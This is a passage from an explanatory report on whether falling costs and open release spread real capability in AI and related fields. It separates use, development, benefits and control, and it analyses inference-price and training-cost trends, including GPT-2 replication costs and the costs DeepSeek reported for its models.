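# Falling costs and open release in AI, synthetic biology and quantum computing, and who gains capability

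## What does it mean for a technology to be democratised?

The democratisation of a technology is its spread from a few rich or powerful organisations to a much wider public. In the early 2010s people spoke this way about 3D printers, which ordinary buyers could by then afford, build and run. Today they say it mostly of artificial intelligence (AI), and sometimes of synthetic biology, the design and engineering of living organisms, and of quantum computing, which exploits quantum physics to do certain calculations. Behind the word stands a claim about how technologies develop:

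1. The cost of the technology falls.
2. The people who design it share their designs, or others copy them.
3. So capability spreads, until almost anyone has it.

Capability is what a person or organisation can do with a technology, as opposed to what it may own or download. Steps 1 and 2 are about prices and designs, while step 3 is about people and could be false even if the other two were true.

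### Where the claim comes from

In 2003 the biotechnology researcher Rob Carlson published "The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies", which the Federation of American Scientists excerpts in its *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 2.0*. Scientists had recently assembled a working poliovirus genome from short pieces of DNA that they ordered by mail. Carlson reasoned that because many kinds of laboratory work use made-to-order DNA, the speed at which DNA-making capacity grows is "a measure of the improvement in our ability to manipulate biological systems". But this measure doesn't show how many people have that ability, since a field can double its output of DNA while the number of people who know what to do with it stays the same.

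Twenty years later, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar presented the idea as something close to a law of history in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI; Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. They argue that almost every basic technology, from pickaxes to phones, follows one path: "it gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates, far and wide". They treat AI and synthetic biology as the two core technologies of the coming wave, and quantum computing as only an "associated" one, alongside robotics.

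That difference is less clear in Bhaskar and Suleyman's own summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, a service for readers of non-fiction. They list quantum computers among the tools that will give power to anyone who wants it, because "everyone gets access", and say that "not just technology but capability" will spread. They support this with the falling prices of AI and DNA sequencing, but give no price for quantum computers.

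In a review of Suleyman and Bhaskar's book for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) treated falling costs as at least as important to its thesis as scientific breakthroughs, and took from it the idea of "a sweeping democratization of power". Suleyman and Bhaskar are more guarded. They expect the wave of new technology to both centralise and decentralise power, with vast new companies and stronger authoritarian states growing up alongside newly capable small groups.

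*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper against restricting access to AI models, discusses a milder form of the claim. On this view, the present gap in computing power between rich and poor countries may be temporary, because expensive technologies usually start with a few producers and early buyers and then become ordinary goods. The paper treats this as a plausible objection to its own position and cites the falling price of using AI as partial support for it.

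### Use, development, benefits and control

Some of the disagreement is about the word. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies used "democratise" for four aims. One is wider *use*, where lower prices and simpler interfaces let more people work with the technology. Another is wider *development*, where more people can help to build or adapt it. For instance, more than a thousand volunteers spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.

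Wider sharing of *benefits*, which Seger and colleagues call profits, means that more people receive the wealth AI produces. This could happen through taxes or a pledge such as the proposed Windfall Clause, under which a company commits in advance to giving away part of its profits once they pass a threshold, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Wider *control* gives the people AI affects a say in how companies and governments build, release and restrict it, for example through citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery.

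A technology can spread in one of these senses but not in another. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers have much use for an AI system that discovers drugs, and anyone who has one could use it to find poisons for chemical weapons. Seger and colleagues point out that a small group could run such a system under tight restrictions while the medicines went to everyone who needed them. This would spread the benefits widely without widening use of the system.

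Use and development of a technology can also spread without the public having a say in its release. Stability AI let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company's chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, defended this as a way to keep a powerful technology from "a centralised, unelected entity". The release let more people use and develop the technology, but the company decided to release it without any public process.

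Seger and colleagues rank control above the rest. They argue that wider access is good only if it fits the interests and values of those it affects, and that the public will sometimes prefer restrictions, as it does with certain medicines. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, also hold that democratising AI requires democratic governance. The ranking can be disputed, since a person may have good reason to want a tool that a majority would vote to restrict. Even so, giving people access to a technology is different from giving them control over it. Seger and colleagues prefer the term "broad accessibility" for simply making something available to all.

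Few writers take that much care. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a survey of how papers in language processing and machine learning use the term, found that 59 per cent of those that spoke of democratising a technology did not state how it would happen, and 75 per cent did not state its purpose. The stated goals were mainly more access and use, especially for people without expertise. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of common stories about AI, concludes more harshly that democratisation of large systems amounts to a lease, in which customers get access and the owner keeps control. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) credits downloadable models with distributing the capacity to "develop, govern, and benefit from AI", as though a single release delivered all three.

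The claim about falling costs and shared designs is about who can use and develop a technology. Concluding that its benefits or control over it are also shared requires further premises, which need their own evidence.

### What an AI model is, and what its owner can share

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model produces from a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these numbers through training. They feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that it does better. The first and most computationally intensive stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

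Inference happens each time somebody runs the finished model to get an answer or a piece of work. Training and inference both use compute, or computing power, which can be measured in operations, chips or money. Someone who obtains a finished model pays for inference but not for the original training.

Companies commonly price inference by the token, which is a short word or part of a word. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. The price per token can be misleading because models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job, and some produce long hidden reasoning that the customer also pays for. Suppose one model charges $2 per million tokens and needs 10,000 of them for a task, while another charges $1 per million and needs 40,000. The task costs two cents on the first model and four cents on the second, even though the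 second charges half as much per token.

An owner can share all of a technology, part of it or none. With a closed AI model, people outside the company can at most send requests, through an app or their own software, while the weights stay on machines run by the developer or a licensed host. Anthropic's Claude models work this way. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

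An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta attached restrictive licence conditions to Llama and published the code for running the model but not the code for training it. People often call Llama open source anyway. Specialists still disagree about exactly which parts a developer must release for a model to count as open source.

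Someone who downloads the weights alone therefore has a working model and can adapt it, but lacks the means to make another like it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that releases of mid-sized models change nothing about who controls AI, because the other ingredients for creating one are always missing. That is a fair complaint about development from scratch, but it leaves out how much people can do with a finished model and the fact that the developer cannot take the file back.

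### Two prices

Suppose the best phone on sale costs $1,000. Three years later, the same phone costs $300 and the new best phone costs $1,200. Whether phones have become cheaper depends on the comparison, because the old phone's capabilities now cost 70 per cent less but having the best phone costs 20 per cent more.

The price of a fixed capability is what it costs at a given date to match a level of performance first reached earlier. The price of the best capability is what it costs to get the most capable technology available at that date, which in AI means a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. The two prices can move in opposite directions for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a more than 280-fold fall, in about two years, in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading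 system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A fair comparison must also separate the cost of running a model, which the first figure measures, from the cost of developing one, which the second measures.

Bhaskar and Suleyman make a claim about who will have the best technology, but support it with evidence about the price of a fixed level of capability. They argue that the most powerful technologies belonged to governments and a rich elite in earlier eras, and that this will no longer hold for the leading technologies of our time. Their evidence is that computation that would have cost tens of millions of dollars a few years ago is now widespread. Even if that is true, the thesis could still be wrong, because whoever could spend tens of millions then can presumably spend them now on something better.

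How much it matters that someone else has a stronger model depends on the task. A person who wants help with a formal letter only needs a model that is good enough, even if a bank has a better one. For two companies racing to the same discovery, what matters is how their models compare. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), AI systems that carry out research could open scientific expertise to many more people, but the organisations that can afford the most capable ones may end up choosing which questions those systems investigate. A gain in efficiency that helps newcomers reach an existing level of capability can also help the richest organisations reach a higher one.

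### From a design to a capability

To use a technology, a person or organisation needs a design or model, the equipment to run it, money, skill and permission. Lacking any one of these is enough to prevent its use. A university with free model weights and good programmers but no suitable chips, for example, cannot run the model. A steep fall in one price may therefore change very little, while a modest change that supplies what is missing may change a lot.

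Seger and colleagues similarly argue that sharing models is only one part of democratising development. People also need compute and, in some places, a decent internet connection or data storage. The thousand volunteers behind BLOOM relied on a company, Hugging Face, to coordinate them and on the French government to fund the work.

Skill is the easiest requirement to overlook. Suleyman and Bhaskar recount a seminar on technology risks at which a professor showed that a machine for making DNA now costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a bench in a garage. The professor argued that anyone with graduate training in biology, or an enthusiasm for teaching themselves online, could use it. The machine's price is easy to check, but it is much harder to establish that enthusiasm can replace graduate training, and the talk's conclusion, that a single person could probably kill a billion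 people, depends on that. AI tools may supply some of the missing skill, for instance by writing code for people who barely program, although Seger and colleagues mention a worry that such users trust the tools too much and end up with less secure code.

Users need different things to use closed and open-weight models. A closed model comes with the hardware already running and an interface that requires little expertise, so the customer mainly needs money and the company's continuing consent. Users of an open-weight model need far less consent, but they must obtain or rent chips and know how to set the model up.

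Permission covers laws, licences and an owner's decision to grant or refuse access. Withholding it is sometimes a weak barrier. Seger and colleagues describe how Meta tried to prevent misuse of its first LLaMA model by giving the weights only to approved researchers, and how someone leaked them to the public within about a week. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that copies a style in generated images, but one person rebuilt it in 11 days on top of Stable Diffusion. That person already had a model to build on, a computer that could run it and the skill to do the work, and lacked only permission.

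## How fast is the price of using AI falling?

To track the price of a fixed capability, researchers choose a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) and a score that a well-known model once reached on it. At each later date, they look for the cheapest model that scores at least as well. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. A steady percentage fall is a straight line on that scale, so the slope gives the yearly rate of decline.

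In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, measured how far the price of reaching a given score had fallen on six benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33 per cent. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By late February 2024 a model from the French company Mistral matched or beat that score for $6, and a week later Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku did so for 50 cents. In December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53 per cent for 12 cents.

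Epoch AI put this decline at a factor of 40 a year, based on a line fitted to six models. The actual price fell from $37.50 to 12 cents over 21 months, a factor of about 27 a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's real price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's. With so few models, the estimate depends heavily on how the line is fitted.

For other milestones, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. The highest figure is for matching GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on the same science questions. That price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months, and the trend is based on four models. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) called the earlier data less than ideal evidence because they did not account for reasoning models, which work through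 a problem at length before answering. The data were also unusually vulnerable to distortion by models that had seen the test questions in training or that developers had tuned to do well on tests.

### Pricing the whole task

A group at MIT priced the whole test instead of the token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, took Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest token prices on offer at the time. They recovered those prices, which run from April 2024 to October 2025, from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. For GPQA Diamond this gave them 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted the following equation:

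log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

Here the price is the cost of running a model through the whole benchmark. The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent to reflect that going from 90 to 95 per cent usually takes much more computation than going from 50 to 55. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs. β₂, the number of interest, measures how the price changes over time among models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67 a year, the price each year is e^−1.67, or 0.19, times the previous year's price, which is a 5.3-fold fall.

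Their main analysis leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. The table gives the yearly fall in price for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | All good-value models | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times |
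| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, overall, the price of using AI falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for buyers who choose the best-value models. When all models are included, the yearly declines are smaller, at a factor of 3.8 for science, 7.0 for mathematics and 1.6 for software.

The software figure deserves little confidence. It rests on 13 data points, and its interval reaches below 1, so the data are compatible with no fall in price, or even a rise. This gap in the evidence matters because writing software is one of the main things businesses pay AI to do.

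The rate also depends heavily on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their science score, the price fell by a factor of about 31 a year in the highest band but only 1.7 in the lowest. So prices are falling fastest for abilities that were recently scarce and expensive. The sort of help that models could give years ago is already cheap, and its price is now falling slowly.

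These estimates are mostly far below Epoch AI's, partly because Epoch AI tracked the price per token. That measure overstates the saving because it leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models use on each question. Gundlach and colleagues also started in April 2024, after some of the steepest early price cuts, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI.

The price per token can also rise while the cost of achieving the same result falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach a similar score. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell about threefold, less than the number of tokens did, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

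### Why the same performance gets cheaper

Part of the fall comes from cheaper computation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. But growth of 49 per cent a year is a factor of about 1.5, which leaves most of a fivefold or tenfold fall unexplained.

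More of the fall in price comes from models that do less work for each token. In an earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues explain that the cost of serving a model depends above all on its active parameters, the weights it uses to produce a given token. The chip must fetch each of these weights from memory and do arithmetic with it. Developers can reduce the number of active parameters by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by building a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts of which only a few are active for any one token. Training a small model for longer than usual also helps, since it can then match a larger one.

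Better serving software lowers the cost of running a model of a given size. Providers store the results of processing a text so that the model does not have to process it again. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Developers have also trained models to reason more briefly.

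The remaining cause is competition. A company can charge well above its costs while no rival matches its model's performance, but has to cut its margin when one catches up. To separate this effect from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any firm with suitable chips can host one, so no host should be able to charge much more than the cost of running it. The price of good-value open-weight models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. The cost of a fixed amount of chip performance fell by 30 per cent a year over the same period, so hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves a factor of about 3 a year for better algorithms, defined broadly to include the serving software.

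The distinction matters for how long prices can keep falling, because competition can remove a profit margin only once, whereas engineers may go on finding better methods for years. In the mathematics results, the gap between 11.7 times for all models and 4.7 times for open-weight ones suggests that shrinking margins caused much of the fall. This separation is rough, though. The confidence interval for the algorithmic share on the science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and hosts differ in how quickly they serve a model, which also affects what they charge. The earlier post, which used a different benchmark and method, put the technical share at 3 to 12 times. It also found that input token prices were falling almost twice as fast as output token prices, so users of reasoning models, which produce a lot of output, gain less than others.

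### The bill for the best results

Despite the rapid fall in prices, the cost of testing new models stayed flat or rose in the data that Gundlach and colleagues gathered. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, and testing some models cost thousands of dollars. The newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, which offset the savings.

The price of AI at a given quality can fall while a user's bill stays the same or rises. Suppose a task costs $100 today and will cost between $10 and $20 in a year at the same quality. The user wants a better result, so they switch to a method that needs more computation, such as a larger model or one that tries the problem several times and keeps the best attempt. If the price of computation at a given quality falls tenfold and the new method needs ten times as much of it, the bill is still $100, as it is with a fivefold fall and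 five times the computation. If the price falls fivefold and the method needs ten times the computation, the bill rises to $200. The user is better off in each case, because the old quality is available for $20 or less, but they spend no less than before.

This directly affects university groups that evaluate AI, because they have to test the newest models and can't settle for last year's quality. Gundlach and colleagues mention one team that spent $5,000 testing how well GPT-4 handled long texts, and argue that such costs have helped move evaluation towards private firms with more capital. Those firms publish some of their results but keep the rest private, including much of the data on costs.

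### Prices in late 2026

Developers' price lists give the price per token of the best models, but not what a task costs on them. The 2026 figures below come from OpenAI's *API Pricing* for June, a later OpenAI list, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, and Google Cloud. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures come from Everpure, a data-storage company.

| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
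|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | autumn 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | autumn 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | before Fable 5.2 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | to 30 November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
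| Gemini 4 Carbon | from 1 December 2026 | $4 | $20 |

The price of output from OpenAI's most expensive flagship model fell steeply between 2023 and 2025, then climbed most of the way back. A million output tokens cost five times as much in autumn 2026 as in August 2025. Part of the increase reflects a new, higher tier, Astra, which OpenAI calls "GPT-6 Pro" in its help pages. OpenAI gives the plain name GPT-6 to Sol, whose output costs the same as GPT-5's did, so customers who stayed with the standard model saw little change in the price per token.

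The other two companies' prices moved in opposite directions. Google's price for Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on 1 December, when an introductory offer ended. Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, although the new model scored 49 per cent on a hard coding benchmark, up from 32 per cent for the old one. So the price of the best capability doesn't always rise from one model to the next.

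Few businesses pay list prices on all their tokens. Providers charge less for input they have already stored, often a tenth of the normal rate or less, and large customers get discounts. Records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, show that in April 2026 its customers paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 and $2.31 for GPT-4o, which is about two years older.

Analysts also publish indexes of the average price customers pay, weighted by how much they use each model. According to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), an index from the data firm Silicon Data fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to under $1 in October. Ramp's index, which covers spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, fell by 48 per cent from a peak of $1.22 in late February.

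The mix of models behind such an index keeps changing, so it doesn't track the price of a fixed capability or of the best one. Some of the fall came from real price cuts. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, by 80 per cent. But businesses were also choosing weaker models. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, by Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian, puts the most capable models' share of tokens at 45 per cent in early September, down from a peak of 53 per cent in August. Some companies had set cheaper models as the default for their staff. The growing use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, also lowered the average, because an agent rereads a lot of stored text at the discounted rate.

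Over a longer period, the same index understates how fast a fixed capability has become cheaper, because customers have also moved to better models. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) used Ramp's data to compare January 2025 with November 2026. The average price per token fell by only about half in those 22 months, even though the price of a given level of performance had been falling 5- to 10-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Token use grew about 85-fold and spending about 29-fold, which implies that the price per token fell by about two thirds rather than half. With either figure, customers paid less for each token but spent far more in total. Token prices fell even though the rent for AI chips rose by 48 per cent over the past year.

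That growth in spending may be slowing. Phillips reports that token use by Ramp's customers kept rising in August and September 2026 while their spending stayed flat. Kharazian said this had not happened before.

### Does heavier inference cancel the savings?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the rising cost of using the most capable AI may be a lasting problem. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he builds on the work of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need for it, and a model's "time horizon" as the length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. To find out what it costs to reach them, Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the number of hours a person would take.

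METR had published a chart of how each model's time horizon grew with spending per task. Ord used it to find the point where each model did an hour's worth of human work most cheaply. The lowest hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rose quickly on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it fails half the time.

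Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that progress on METR's measure depends partly on unsustainable spending, and that practical use will lag further behind what is possible in principle. Ord cautioned that the chart covered few models and that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI ones, so the true costs could be several times lower.

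In related work, Ord argues more generally that reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that developers use to produce reasoning models, improves a model largely by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but somebody must pay for the longer output every time the model runs.

In its reply, Epoch AI accepts much of this but disputes that the burden lasts. Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, so the analysis could not show how much cheaper the same ability later became. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If a complex job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

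The reply itself gives two reasons to doubt this trend. Models below a certain size may never be capable general agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and do better on benchmarks than in other work. If so, the real fall in price is smaller than the measured one.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenges Ord's reading of the newest models. Its analysis compares the cost of an AI agent at its time horizon with the cost of a person doing the same task, and finds that this ratio has not risen from one leading model to the next. Time horizons kept doubling about every three months even when the analysis capped the AI's spending at 1/32 of the human cost. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a longer task takes more computation, just as it takes a person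 more hours, so AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. Ord worked from a single chart with uncertain prices, so the case that hourly costs are rising is the weaker one.

Even so, Ord is right that the first users of a new ability may pay a great deal for it. That is compatible with Epoch AI's point, which is about what later users pay. If the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a tenfold fall takes 12 to 17 months. An organisation that can afford only a tenth of the opening price therefore waits a year or more for something a richer one can use immediately, and by then the richer one may have moved on to a better model.

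Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that a rapid increase in the compute people use to run models would make open-weight models somewhat less important. People who download the weights for free still have to pay for the compute to run them.

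## Who can afford to train a capable model?

Someone has to train a model before anyone can download or run it. Each year it costs less to train a model as good as an existing one, but more to train the best one.

### The price of repeating GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in 2019. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculates that this took 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors a week at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a combined measure of 22 tests. The training took about three hours on one rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73.

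Karpathy's nanochat code is public and only about 8,000 lines long. Willison's *nanochat* describes the first version, which took 12 hours to slightly outperform GPT-2 on a machine that rented for about $24 an hour. The project's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* records the improvements since then. The last two costs marked "about" in the table are the hours multiplied by $24.

| Date | Training run | Time | Cost |
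|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original GPT-2 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| 2024 | Karpathy's earlier replication | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | First version of nanochat | 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| February 2026 | nanochat | 2.76 hours | about $66 |

From 2019 to January 2026 the cost fell about 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post on training efficiency, breaks down the fall before 2024. Computation became about ten times cheaper. Better training data, used more sensibly, cut the amount of computation needed about threefold. Those two changes would bring $50,000, the upper estimate of the original cost, down to about $1,700. The remaining gap, a little over twofold, probably comes from software that keeps the chips busier. Some of the underlying figures could be off by a factor of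 four, according to the post.

GPT-2 is now too weak for most practical work, but some old models are still widely used. Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing* gives the examples of CLIP, an OpenAI model for images, and Whisper, which handles speech. Hugging Face thinks training such models today would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

### How quickly training becomes more efficient

Algorithmic progress in training means a fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It leaves out cheaper chips.

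Estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the reduction at a factor of 2 to 6 per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less computation. The median factor was about 10, but individual cases ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the least computation that any model had needed to reach a given score.

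In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the computation needed to achieve a given result falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Across that range, a result that takes $10 million of computation today would cost between $200,000 and $5 million next year, even if chips get no cheaper.

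The GPT-2 case shows that tenfold yearly improvement doesn't happen in every case. Seven years at that rate would have brought the cost of repeating GPT-2 below one cent, even without cheaper chips, but it actually costs about $70. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also analysed a public competition to train a small GPT-2-like model as fast as possible, and found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stayed fixed.

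One explanation is that the largest gains appear only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. An earlier study estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the tested innovations gave less than a tenfold gain in total, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from everything else at less than tenfold too.

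Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. In a small training run of 10^15 operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result. In a run with 30 times as much computation, it needed 26 times less. They estimate that most of the efficiency gains they can explain come from the switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Both changes bring larger gains as the computing budget grows. If this is right, algorithmic progress has favoured developers who already had the most computing power.

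The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but limited. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so the results for large runs are extrapolations. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which Ho thinks explain much of the progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by other models. Small developers can use such data too, at least when somebody publishes it.

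### The price of the most expensive runs

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training, so outsiders have to estimate it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 models, each of which ranked in the top ten for training computation when it was released.

They began with the price of the chips, servers and networking equipment. Because the hardware is still usable after training, they charged each run only for the value that the hardware lost in the meantime. They assumed that this value falls by about 28 per cent over a year as better chips arrive, and used a simple approximation:

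cost of hardware ≈ value of each chip × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, is worth $30,000 at the start of a run and is losing value at a rate of 0.32 a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that loss comes to about $1.10 per hour of use. A run of 10 million chip-hours then costs about $11 million plus electricity.

On this basis, the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate.

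Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff for four models, including GPT-4. They counted the contributors named in each model's paper, assumed a typical contributor had spent about a fifth of their working time on the model, and valued a full year of work at about $330,000. Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of each model's development cost, and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

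Training costs now seem to be rising faster. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures put their growth at 3.5 times a year. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year. Dividing 5 by 1.5 gives about 3.3, which roughly accounts for the rise in cost.

Epoch AI estimates that the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million. It multiplied 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour. A separate calculation based on the hardware's depreciation gave the same figure, but both rely on xAI's vague public statements about how much computation it used. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, puts the most expensive known run at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, so Grok 4 is still close to the record among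 published estimates.

The amount a developer must be able to spend to stay among the leaders has kept growing, although not every new model costs more to train than the last. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

### What the final run leaves out

The GPT-2 figures and the Grok 4 estimate both cover only the final run, which produces the finished model. A newcomer has to pay for much more than that. Cottier and colleagues estimate the price of the hardware that trained GPT-4 at $800 million, 20 times their estimate for the run itself. Renting hardware avoids most of that outlay, but a newcomer still has to pay to find out what to run.

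DeepSeek's published figures show how misleading the cost of a final training run can be. The Chinese company's technical report on its V3 model (December 2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip for the Chinese market, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the main training, an extension that let the model handle longer texts, and a short final adjustment stage. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used.

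DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* (September 2025) that R1 cost $294,000 to train. That paid for turning V3's base model into a reasoning model, mostly by reinforcement learning. A developer without V3 would have had to train the base model first, and the final runs for both cost about $5.9 million in total.

These numbers are plausible for what they cover, and they reflect real efficiency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as OpenAI's o1, a comparable model, although the figure for o1 is speculative. But many people mistook $5.6 million or $294,000 for the cost of building a company like DeepSeek.

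Better evidence on the full cost became available in January 2026, when two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took each company's reported spending on research compute over a year and estimated the cost of its final training runs from what was known about its released models. They also included an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

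| Company | Research compute in one year | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

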